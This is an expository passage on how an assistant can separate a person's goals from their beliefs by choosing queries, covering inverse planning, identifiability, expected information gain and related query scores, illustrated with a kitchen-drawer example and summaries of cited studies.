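# Choosing queries and situations that tell what a person believes from what they want

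## Why one action fits several explanations

Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and economists study it as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that, despite separate origins, they now use nearly the same mathematics. Cognitive scientists use the term inverse planning for an approach in which an observer starts with a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, then uses it to infer beliefs and desires from the actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces that approach to work from 2005 onwards.

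What people do depends on what they want, what they believe and how they decide, so a wrong guess about one of these can cancel a wrong guess about another and still predict their actions correctly. A human or machine assistant that only watches people often can't tell which explanation is right. One that can also arrange situations and ask questions may be able to, and choosing the right situations and questions is a problem of experimental design.

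Take a kitchen with two drawers. The left one holds coffee and the right one tea. Ana comes in and opens the left drawer. At least three explanations fit:

- H1: Ana wants tea and wrongly believes that it is in the left drawer.
- H2: Ana wants coffee and knows where it is.
- H3: Ana wants tea, knows that it is on the right, and opens the left drawer out of habit.

Each explanation calls for different help. Under H1, the assistant should tell Ana that the tea is on the right. Under H2, she needs no help finding anything. Under H3, she already knows where the tea is, so a reminder may help this morning but will do little for tomorrow. Moving the tea to the drawer she reaches for would help more. Under H2, however, that same move would hide the coffee from her when she had known where it was.

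### Goal, belief, planner, policy

This section uses four terms to separate the parts of an explanation. A person's *goal* is a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A *belief* is the set of probabilities the person assigns to states of the world or to the effects of actions, and it may be wrong. The *planner* is the rule that turns the goal and beliefs into actions, and it includes all of the person's biases and reasoning limits. The resulting *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation.

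An explanation $h$ is then a triple of goal $R$, belief $b$ and planner $p$, and the likelihood of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is the probability that the resulting policy gives it:

$$P(a \mid s, h) = \pi_h(a \mid s), \qquad \pi_h = p(R, b).$$

The assistant sees actions drawn from $\pi_h$, and never sees $R$, $b$ or $p$ themselves.

Most work in this area uses one planner as its starting point, the softmax or "noisily rational" rule:

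$$P(a \mid s, h) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_h(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_h(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q_h(s,a)$ is the value the person expects from action $a$, given their own beliefs, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options, only the difference in value matters. If $D$ is the first option's value minus the second's, the probability of choosing the first is $1/(1+e^{-\beta D})$. For example, this probability is about 0.9 when $D = 1$ and $\beta = 2.2$.

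The source of the noise is a matter of interpretation. In the economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out, the person always chooses the best option, but each option's value includes a private shock, a passing reason that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the observer's probabilities are exactly softmax. An early Bayesian version of IRL, from 2007, instead treats departures from the best option as mistakes. Suppose H2 is true and Ana opens the right drawer one morning in ten. On the economists' reading, she wanted tea that day, while on the other reading she made a mistake. Both readings use the same formula but imply opposite advice for an assistant.

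Now put Ana into it. Let $q$ be the probability she gives to "the tea is on the left and the coffee on the right", and let $w$ be how much more she values tea than coffee (negative if she prefers coffee). The left drawer beats the right one, in her eyes, by

$$D = (2q - 1)\,w.$$

Under H1, $q = 1$ and $w = 1$, so $D = 1$. Under H2, $q = 0$ and $w = -1$, so $D = 1$ again because the two minus signs cancel. Under H3, $q = 0$ and $w = 1$, which gives $-1$, but the planner has a habit worth 2 points in favour of the left drawer, which raises the total to 1. All three explanations give "left" a probability of 0.9. The probability is also 0.9 if Ana is only 75% sure that the tea is on the left but wants it twice as much ($0.5 \times 2 = 1$).

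The drawer example is one case of a general problem. Rawat and Rust show that under softmax, the choice probabilities in a situation determine only the differences between the actions' values. With ten states and two actions, a policy contains 10 free numbers, while the reward function, the beliefs about how actions change the state, and the discount factor (how much the person cares about later rewards) together contain 211, by their count.

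If the planner leaves out habits and $\beta$ absorbs them as noise, the assistant can mistake a habit for a preference. Under such a planner, an Ana who wants tea and knows where it is opens the left drawer one time in ten, and five times in a row about once in 100,000. An Ana who wants coffee opens it five times in a row 59% of the time. So if Ana wants tea but opens the left drawer every morning out of habit, the assistant would conclude that she wants coffee, and become surer of it each morning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who wishes to quit. A model can predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

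### Working out goals and beliefs together

Bayes' rule weighs the explanations. The assistant starts with a prior probability for each, multiplies it by the likelihood of every action seen, and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(h \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(h)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, h).$$

Bayesian models of theory of mind (the attribution of mental states to others) infer a person's goals and beliefs together from their actions. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) apply such a model to a player who walks through a maze, collecting keys from boxes to reach one of four gems. Their program lists every combination of a gem and an arrangement of keys and gives each a starting weight. After each step, it multiplies each weight by the softmax probability that a player seeking that gem, with the keys arranged that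 way, would take that step. In this version the player always knows where the keys are, so the program is uncertain about the player's beliefs only because it is uncertain about the maze.

Ana's case needs beliefs that can be false. Leave habit aside for a moment and take the four combinations of goal and belief as equally likely at first. She opens the left drawer once:

| Ana wants | Ana believes the tea is | Prior | Probability of "left" | Posterior |
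|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | on the left (H1) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| tea | on the right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| coffee | on the left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| coffee | on the right (H2) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Adding up the rows for each drink gives a probability of 0.5 that Ana wants tea, the same as before her action. The probability that she believes the tea is on the left is also unchanged. The action gave information only about how her goal and belief are related, so anyone who now learns what she believes can say what she wants with 90% confidence.

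Different priors change the numbers but don't solve the problem. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Ana knows her own kitchen. One reach to the left then raises the probability that she wants coffee from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second reach, made with the same beliefs, raises it to 0.89. Further reaches bring it closer to 0.9 but never above it, because 0.9 is the probability the assistant assigned at the start to Ana knowing her kitchen.

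Allowing for false beliefs can greatly affect how well a model matches people's judgments about what someone believes. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20 scenarios in which a player may be wrong or unsure about the keys. People watched the scenarios and rated sentences about what the player believed. The full model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.76, but the correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers forced the model to assume that the player already knew where everything was. The ratings are other people's guesses about the player, so these correlations measure agreement with human observers. The researchers also tuned the full model's parameters to these same ratings, but the gap between the two versions is too wide for tuning to explain.

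*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the drawer example. Its test has 134 videos of a simulated person searching fridges and cabinets, with 600 questions about the person's goals and beliefs. Every belief question specifies the goal ("If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine..."), because many would otherwise have no good answer. GPT-4V, a 2023 model long since superseded, got 94% of the questions right when a person about to open a container was correct about its contents, but only 13% when the person was mistaken. People scored about 96% on both. An assistant that erred as GPT-4V did would choose H2 every time, because it would infer Ana's belief from what was actually in the drawer.

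In a real house, the hard step is estimating the likelihood, which is how probable an action is for a person with a given goal and belief. Jin and colleagues got these probabilities from a fine-tuned language model. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a human partner. A language model similarly predicts the partner's moves under each candidate target, then compares the predictions with the moves so far.

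### When more watching adds nothing

Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, a dictionary entry for economists, call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution for almost every possible observation. For an assistant that can choose what to observe, the definition needs a reference to the choices. Call anything that the assistant can set up or ask in order to see a response a *query*. Explanations $h$ and $h'$ are *observationally equivalent* relative to a set of queries $\mathcal{Q}$ if

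$$P(y \mid q, h) = P(y \mid q, h') \quad \text{for every query } q \in \mathcal{Q} \text{ and every response } y.$$

A feature of the explanation, such as the goal, is *identifiable* from $\mathcal{Q}$ if all explanations that are equivalent relative to $\mathcal{Q}$ agree on it. The whole explanation is identifiable only if no two explanations are equivalent. This is the usual condition in statistics, which *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) states as a one-to-one map from parameters to distributions of data.

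Suppose the only query in $\mathcal{Q}$ is to watch Ana reach for a drawer. H1, H2 and H3 all give "left" a probability of 0.9, so when she opens the left drawer, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by 0.9 and then divides by 0.9. If she opens the right drawer, a factor of 0.1 cancels in the same way. The three probabilities would stay the same even if we watched her for a thousand mornings. The expected information gain of this query (the average drop in uncertainty from its answer) is zero.

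This holds only if Ana's beliefs are the same each time. In a real kitchen, her first reach changes them because she looks into the drawer and sees coffee. If she wants coffee she takes it, and if she wants tea she closes the drawer and turns to the other one. Jin and colleagues based one of their question types on this behavior, in which a person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. H1 and H3 also predict different actions the next morning, since Ana now goes right if she was merely mistaken, but probably goes left again if she has a habit. Recording her for another two seconds, or another day, is therefore a different query from stopping when she reaches the handle.

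Equivalence is also a matter of degree. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), which deals with cause and effect in statistics, distinguishes point identification, where only one value of the target remains possible, from partial identification, where the data rule out some values but leave several. In that framework, which one applies depends on the target, the data and the assumptions together. If we assume Ana has no habits, watching her reaches eventually rules out two of the four rows in the table and leaves H1 and H2. If we allow for habits, watching her need not rule out any goal or belief. An assistant may still guess right, but the data give no grounds for the guess.

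Whether watching is enough also depends on what the assistant needs to learn. Watching Ana is enough to predict what she will do tomorrow with the same beliefs in the same kitchen, because all three explanations agree on that, but it doesn't show what she would thank the assistant for. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the same logic to people who rate an AI system's behaviour after seeing only part of it. Even when the raters' beliefs are known, several reward functions may fit their ratings. This ambiguity is harmless if any difference between reward functions that leaves the ratings unchanged also leaves the value of the behaviour unchanged, and the paper calls a model of the raters' beliefs complete when it meets this condition.

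### Writing the list of explanations

Other people are a decent source of candidate explanations. Evans and colleagues showed 31 people a map on which a figure starts along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but ends up in a donut shop, even though another branch of the shop is slightly nearer the start. When asked to explain this in their own words, some people wrote that he hadn't known about the nearer branch, some that he liked the farther one better, and some that he had given in to temptation on the way. These explanations involve a belief, a preference and a bias, as with Ana. Few answers fell outside the researchers' categories, and the three explanations that their model scored highest were the three that people gave most often. We can learn from these results which explanations occur to observers, but not which one is true.

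When an explanation is missing from the list, the remaining explanations get credit for its share of the evidence, and nothing in the result shows the omission. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), Alice and Bob share several dishes at a meal. A standard inverse-planning model, which doesn't represent their relationship, infers that each of them wants to taste everything. The opposite error is to put no limits on the planner. The 2 points for Ana's habit were chosen to make H3 fit, and choosing another number could make any other combination of desire and belief fit equally well. The impossibility result for planners and rewards in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) depends on this freedom.

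Beliefs are probabilities, so there are infinitely many, and a program has to limit itself to a grid of them. In their model with false beliefs, Ying and colleagues divided probability into three equal parts and spread them over the possible arrangements of keys. This grid was fine enough for the sentences they wanted to test, such as "the key is more likely in box 1 than box 2". With two arrangements it gives four beliefs (the first arrangement has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1), and with ten arrangements it gives 220. Ten parts over ten arrangements would give 92,378, and the program would still have to pair each belief with every goal. If the list of beliefs is small enough, the program can go through all of it instead of drawing samples, as in the model in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026).

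How the explanations are divided into a list also sets the prior, sometimes without anyone noticing. If H1, H2 and H3 each get a probability of one third, the assistant starts out two-thirds sure that Ana wants tea, because two of the three lines mention tea. Ying and colleagues had a similar problem in their first maze study. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key in box 1", so a uniform prior over arrangements makes it more probable before any evidence comes in. When they gave each sentence even odds instead, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.86 to 0.92. For Ana, it is safer to set priors for goal, belief and planner separately, with any known links between them, and calculate the probability of each line from those.

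How finely the assistant must distinguish explanations depends on what help it can give. Let $g(h)$ be the best thing the assistant can do if $h$ is true. The assistant only needs to identify $g(h)$, so it can merge explanations with the same $g$. For example, an Ana who is two-thirds sure that the tea is on the left and wants it badly needs to hear the same sentence from the assistant as an Ana who is certain, so telling them apart gains nothing. H1 and H3 also merge if the assistant can only fetch the tea, but they separate if it can choose between explaining where the tea is and rearranging the kitchen.

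The assistant should merge H1 and H3 only when it chooses an action, by adding their probabilities. It should still keep a separate likelihood for each, because they predict different behaviour from Ana tomorrow and a merged hypothesis would make predictions that match neither H1 nor H3.

### What the assistant can do besides watch

The assistant can change the surroundings, set a task whose goal it already knows, supply a fact, offer a bet, ask outright, or disturb the habit. For Ana the likeliest responses are these:

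| Query | H1: wants tea, mistaken | H2: wants coffee | H3: wants tea, habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch her reach again, same beliefs | left | left | left |
| Put her in a strange kitchen with glass-fronted drawers | tea | coffee | tea |
| Ask her to fetch tea for a guest | left | right | left |
| Tell her that the tea is on the right | right | left | left |
| Offer a small prize for naming the drawer with the tea | "left" | "right" | "right" |
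| Ask which drink she wants | "tea" | "coffee" | "tea" |
| Have her stop and think before she reaches | left | left | right |

The table assumes that Ana answers sincerely, that she believes what the assistant tells her, and that a pause is enough to break the habit. Even with these assumptions, no single row separates all three explanations. The prize and the question about drinks together separate them, as do several other pairs. Unlike the other rows, telling her where the tea is would already be the right help if H1 is true. This overlap between asking and helping is the subject of assistance games, in which the assistant shares the person's reward but does not know at the start what it is.

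## Scoring a query before asking it

The table of Ana's most likely responses shows which queries can separate which explanations, but not which query the assistant should try first. It leaves out that Ana sometimes opens a drawer against her own preference, and that the assistant may already find one explanation more likely than the others. To choose well, the assistant needs to calculate a score for each query before Ana responds, taking both into account.

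### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(h) = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h)$, counted in bits. It is 0 when one explanation is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. For Ana's three explanations, at one third each, it is 1.58. An answer $y$ to a query $q$ changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and with them the entropy. The expected information gain (EIG) is the average drop, with each answer weighted by how probable the assistant thinks it is:

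$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(h) - \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,H(h\mid y,q).$$

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived this measure from Claude Shannon's work on information. He meant it for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than at a decision. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the methods that grew out of it and give an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

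$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(y\mid q) - \sum_h P(h)\,H(y\mid q,h).$$

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what Ana will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew the right explanation, because Ana's choices are noisy. A query therefore scores well only if the explanations predict different answers.

In query A, the assistant opens both drawers, shows Ana what is in them, closes them and watches her reach. If she was mistaken (H1), she now knows that the tea is on the right and opens the left drawer with probability 0.1. If she wants coffee (H2) or has a habit (H3), the probability stays at 0.9. The average over the three is 0.63, which gives her choice an entropy of 0.95 bits. Someone who knew the right explanation would still face 90/10 odds, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.48 bits, is the information query A is expected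 to provide, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the explanation. If Ana never slipped, it would provide 0.92 bits.

| | Before | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: wants tea, mistaken | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| H2: wants coffee | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| H3: wants tea, habit | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

Query B swaps the contents of the drawers while Ana watches, which puts the tea on the left. Now only H2 predicts "right". Before Ana answers either query, A and B both score 0.48 bits, since each separates one explanation from the other two. After she answers A with "left", H1 is unlikely, so repeating A would score only 0.12 bits. B would score 0.53 bits because it separates H2 from H3, the two more likely explanations. If she then goes left again, the probability of H3 rises to 0.82, and if she goes right, that of H2 rises to 0.89.

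If she had answered "right" to A, repeating A would have been better than asking B, at 0.33 bits against 0.19. An assistant can expect 0.94 bits from the two queries if it picks the second after hearing the first answer, against 0.89 if it commits to A and then B. Rainforth and colleagues likewise say that choosing queries step by step is usually more effective than fixing them all in advance.

These figures hold H3 at 0.9 throughout to keep the arithmetic simple. Under the softmax rule, Ana's habit and her taste for tea would both favor "left" after the swap, which would raise its probability to 0.999 and make B worth 0.73 bits at that stage.

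With two possible answers, this sum is easy to do by hand. Free-form answers are much harder, because the assistant has to estimate the overall probability of every answer it simulates, which means running one simulation inside another. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the standard method's mean squared error falls, at best, in inverse proportion to the two-thirds power of computing time, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much computing time. This is one practical reason to prefer queries with a short list of possible answers.

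### Scores that choose different queries

Robotics researchers often used another score, volume removal, which tries to discard as much of the space of hypotheses as possible with each answer. In practice it comes down to

$$1 - \sum_y P(y\mid q)^2,$$

which is largest when every answer is equally probable. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with identical options reaches this maximum. Suppose the assistant holds out two identical cups of tea and asks Ana to pick one. All three explanations predict even odds, so volume removal gives the cups 0.5 and query A only 0.46. Their information gain is 0. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the query with the least predictable answer, makes the same mistake. Volume removal had worked in earlier studies anyway, and the explanation Bıyık and colleagues give is a little embarrassing: the search for the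 best question usually got stuck before it found the useless one.

A third approach scores a query by how far the rival explanations' predictions diverge. A plain sum over pairs of explanations ignores how probable each one is. It scores A and B equally both at the start and after "left", even though by then A would mostly provide evidence against an explanation with a probability of 5%. Information gain is also a divergence score, but it averages how far each explanation's prediction lies from the blend of them all, weighted by the explanation's current probability.

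None of these scores accounts for what the assistant will do with the answer. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, group the explanations into classes that call for the same decision and draw an edge between every two explanations in different classes. Each edge's weight is the product of the two explanations' probabilities. An answer cuts an edge when it rules out at least one of the two explanations, and the best next query is the one that cuts the most weight on average relative to its cost. Explanations in the same class have no edge between them, so telling them apart adds nothing to a query's score.

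A query's value of information is the expected drop in loss when the assistant picks its best action after hearing the answer instead of before.

These scores can rank queries differently in Ana's case. Suppose the assistant can only bring her a drink, so tea is the right choice under H1 and H3, and coffee is under H2. Suppose also that H1 and H3 each have probability 0.4, that H2 has probability 0.2, and, for the moment, that Ana never slips.

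| Score | A: show both drawers | B: swap the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.97 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Volume removal | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Edge weight cut, out of 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Value of information (drop in the chance of a wrong drink) | 0 | 0.20 |

Query A scores higher on information gain and volume removal because it splits the probability more evenly, 0.4 to 0.6. But tea is the best guess both before A and after either answer to it. Query B settles which drink to bring. It leaves open only whether Ana, if she is a tea drinker, was mistaken or acting out of habit, which doesn't matter to an assistant that only makes drinks. With the 10% slips put back in, A still yields more information (0.51 bits against 0.36), and B still has the higher value (0.10 against 0).

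The number of extra tests needed when a score ignores the classes can grow with the number of explanations. Golovin and colleagues describe a case in which all but one of $n$ explanations fall in a single class, and each test checks whether one particular explanation is correct. Testing the explanation outside that class settles the class in one step, but choosing tests with a score that ignores the classes may take about $n/2$ tests.

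A simple fix is to keep information gain but change the unknown in its formula. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this unknown can be almost any quantity of interest, including one that the explanation determines, such as the right drink. With the right drink as the unknown, A scores 0.17 bits and B scores 0.72.

Golovin and colleagues also tested the scores on the problem of identifying which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. The theories differ mainly in the planner. Each query was a pair of lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars. In simulations with noisy answers and fixed parameters, a fast approximation of edge cutting identified the right theory more accurately than information gain did, and information gain beat random queries. Volume removal, uncertainty sampling and the value of information all did worse than random. When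 the researchers let the theories' parameters vary, information gain was marginally ahead. They then gave 11 people 30 adaptively chosen pairs each and classed seven as maximising expected winnings, two as following prospect theory (in which losses weigh more than gains), and one under each of the other two theories. They acknowledge that the sample is tiny, but the experiment showed that the method runs fast enough to use in a live session.

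The poor results from scoring queries by value of information are a warning to anyone building an assistant. Value of information is the right measure for the last query before acting, but it scores any earlier query zero if that query cannot change the decision by itself, however much it would help the next one.

### Choosing one query at a time

Every score so far measures only the value of the next query. Planning a whole sequence takes far more computation, so nearly everyone picks the query that looks best now, observes the answer and repeats. This greedy selection works well when queries have diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that a query never adds more after others than it would have added before them. Information about the full explanation is submodular if the answers are independent of one another once we know the explanation.

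Bıyık and colleagues use this property to derive a guarantee for questions drawn from a finite list. Greedy selection collects a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the best possible information if it may ask $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions. For 90% of the information, that is 2.3 times as many. However, the theorem they rely on is about choosing a set of questions, and doesn't directly cover choosing each question based on earlier answers. Golovin and colleagues prove an adaptive result for edge cutting. On average, it needs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability of any explanation. This bound is loose, at about 15 times for a thousand equally likely explanations, but it grows slowly as the number of explanations increases. The simplest version of the result assumes answers without noise. *Near-optimal Bayesian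 Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that with noisy answers some edges may survive even after every test, so the assistant has to accept some chance of error.

Greedy selection fails when two queries are informative only together, which happens often when inferring goals from actions. With the four equally likely combinations of goal and belief, neither watching Ana reach nor learning where she thinks the tea is gives any information about which drink she wants, but the two together give 0.53 bits. An assistant that scores each query alone by how much it reveals about her goal would score both zero and might never try either.

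If it scores them by what they reveal about goal and belief jointly, it avoids the trap, because the reach is worth 0.53 bits and learning her belief is worth a full bit. Scoring only information that matters for the decision avoids wasted questions, but it can also hide the value of a first step.

Golovin and colleagues built a more extreme case with 1,024 classes (any power of two would work). One test reveals a hidden switch but gives no information about the class. Ten more tests each reveal one binary digit of the class's number, but the switch scrambles the digits, so these tests are useless until the switch is known. Testing the switch first and then the ten digits identifies the class in 11 tests. Greedy selection by information about the class, or by the value of information, gives all 11 tests a score of zero and instead tries the classes one by one, which takes more than 500 tests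 on average. Edge cutting avoids this because the switch test cuts edges between explanations in different classes even though it leaves the classes equally likely.

A second kind of failure arises when a query changes which queries remain possible. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) gives the example of a vehicle that can take two measurements to locate the source of a drifting contaminant. The greedy vehicle moves left, where it can learn most from the first measurement, and then has to follow the plume when the wind carries it right. A planner that looks ahead goes right from the start. After subtracting a penalty for movement, its expected reward was 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the greedy vehicle.

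In Ana's kitchen, the assistant can separate H1 from the other two hypotheses either by offering her a prize for naming the drawer with the tea or by showing her what is in the drawers. If the answers are equally reliable, both options get the same score. But once she has looked inside, the assistant can't use the prize question to learn what she believed before. The prize should therefore come first, but a one-step score misses this because it doesn't account for how one query affects the next.

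Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, accept that their one-step method is generally worse than planning ahead, but use it because their experiments have to run in real time. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) instead does the heavy computation beforehand, by training a neural network to choose each experiment to maximise the information from the whole sequence.

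### What a question costs the person

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate. It treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Using volume removal, the robot splits the range in half and asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A perfectly consistent person's answer would rule out half the possibilities, but a real person can't tell the two speeds apart.

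Information gain handles this without an extra rule because its second term lowers the score of questions the person would be unsure how to answer. It favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person is sure of. A question scores zero if every version of the person would be equally likely to answer either way, and high if each version would answer firmly but differently. In simulations on four robot tasks, the robot learned the reward faster with information gain than with volume removal. Information gain's questions also drew fewer wrong answers than volume removal's, though only slightly fewer than random questions.

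The researchers then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. The researchers compared the robot's final behaviour only on the two simulated tasks, and participants preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions on both.

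All of this depends on the model of the person. Under the softmax rule, a question is hard when its options are nearly equal in value, and scoring can only help avoid the kinds of difficulty that the model includes. Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", which made wrong answers rarer in simulation.

Even easy questions take time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain. They prove that the robot should stop when the best remaining query scores below zero. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 bits per query. After Ana has gone left once on query A, the swap is still worth making because it gains 0.53 bits. After the swap, neither A nor B is worth another try, because the best remaining gain is 0.19 bits if she went left and 0.23 bits if she went right.

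The proof assumes diminishing returns, so it fails in the same case as greedy selection. If the assistant scores only what it learns about Ana's goal, watching her and asking about her belief each take time and seem to provide no information, so it does neither. The assistant also needs an exchange rate between bits and minutes, which Bıyık and colleagues tuned on simulated users. The value of information needs no such rate because it measures both the question and the help by what the person gains or loses, including any delay to the task.

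Gautheron and colleagues add penalties and preferred outcomes to the same score, for instance to drop test items that take too long. They ran two experiments, using simulations and 200 human participants. In the one that measured ability, adaptive selection needed 30–40% fewer trials than a fixed test. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives usefulness more weight. It describes a program that helps clinicians choose among radiotherapy plans. The program selects plans to show by how good the best one is likely to be for that clinician, then cuts the set to a few that are manageable to compare. The query may therefore already contain the plan the clinician ends up using.

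### Directing questions at what earlier teaching missed

People also struggle to weigh too much at once, whether they are answering questions or teaching by example. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table might keep the cup clear of the laptop but lose track of how close it comes to a bystander. The demonstrations fit both a person who doesn't mind coffee near the bystander and one who minds but wasn't paying attention. A robot that assumes people attend equally to everything will conclude that the person doesn't mind, much as an assistant that doesn't model habits concludes that Ana is a coffee drinker.

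Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct for this before the robot asks anything. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about features the person controlled well. For relevant features the person neglected, which the researchers call underspecified, it discards what it inferred and starts from a flat prior. For features a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it sets the weight close to zero. It then picks pairs of movements by ordinary information gain. Since almost all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, the pairs it picks differ mainly in those.

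The test used a simulated robot arm in two scenes, one with coffee and one with a stove, and measured the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest. The corrected prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest difference, 30.8%, came after four questions in one stove configuration with two neglected features. The corrected prior also beat a version that aimed its questions at the neglected features but left the misleading inferences in place, so aiming the questions does not fully explain the gain.

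Every score used here depends on the assistant's current probabilities, so a confident mistake lowers the score of the query that would expose it. An assistant that is 98% sure Ana wants coffee, with 1% on each of the others, would value the swap at 0.05 bits. If asking had any real downside, the assistant would not try the swap. Merker and colleagues cover the case where the robot can detect where its evidence is poor, while *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for designs that still work when the model itself is wrong.

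The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that feature. Merker and colleagues tested the corrected prior and these explanations with 12 participants, who answered ten questions per task with each of the four combinations of prior and explanation. Each measure improved what the robot learned, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. With explanations, people found the questions easier, understood their purpose better and reported less workload. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not rank the versions with explanations significantly higher.

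The study did not test the diagnosis, because the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features. They also told participants which objectives to pursue, so the answers reflect assigned goals rather than the participants' own. In the simulations, where the robot had to work out the grouping itself, it sometimes misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected and lost good information until the answers replaced it.

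Explanations also have a drawback. When the person attends only to the distance from the bystander, their answers show that they want more of it, but not how much of the other goals they would give up to get it. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was likewise unsure how heavily to weigh the named feature against the rest.

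## Changing the environment to reveal goals

Of the kitchen queries about Ana, the one with glass-fronted drawers best isolates her goal. She can see where both drinks are, so she can't be mistaken about that. The kitchen is also unfamiliar, so she has no habit to follow. Her choice then depends only on what she wants, apart from the occasional slip. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning starts from this simplified case, in which the person's beliefs are correct, the observer knows the planner, and only the reward function is uncertain. Even then, many reward functions usually fit what a person does in one environment. Observing the same person in several well-chosen environments can narrow them down to essentially one.

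### Two kinds of ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward function. In the paper, an environment is everything about a decision problem except the reward: the states, actions, discount factor, and dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action). The paper assumes that the person always acts optimally and that the observer sees what they would do in every state.

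*Representational unidentifiability* arises because different reward functions can describe the same wants. If we multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add the same amount to every state, the optimal policies stay the same in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions match.

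A person who values all states equally may do anything, including exactly what someone with strong preferences would do, so no experiment can rule out total indifference. Amin and Singh require their algorithms to be correct only about people who prefer some states to others.

*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions differ even after rescaling, but lead to the same behaviour in the environment that the observer watches. Watching behaviour in another environment may distinguish them.

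Amin and Singh illustrate this with a person in a walled grid who takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever they start. The person may value only x, or they may also value a second square, y, though less than x, and pass through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. Both explanations fit the same routes. When the experimenter moves the walls, the person's new route shows that they value y. In another layout, the person goes to y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away.

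That last choice also gives a lower limit on y's value. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, the discount factor in Amin and Singh's simulations. Settling at y after four steps is then better than settling at x after eleven only if y is worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of x. The original layout gives an upper limit, because there the person left y for x. If x was three steps away, staying at y would have brought rewards from the first step and going to x only from the third, so y is worth at most $0.8^2$, or 64%, of x.

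### If the experimenter can build anything

If the observer can create any dynamics, Amin and Singh's two-stage algorithm finds the rescaled reward of every state to within a chosen error $\varepsilon$.

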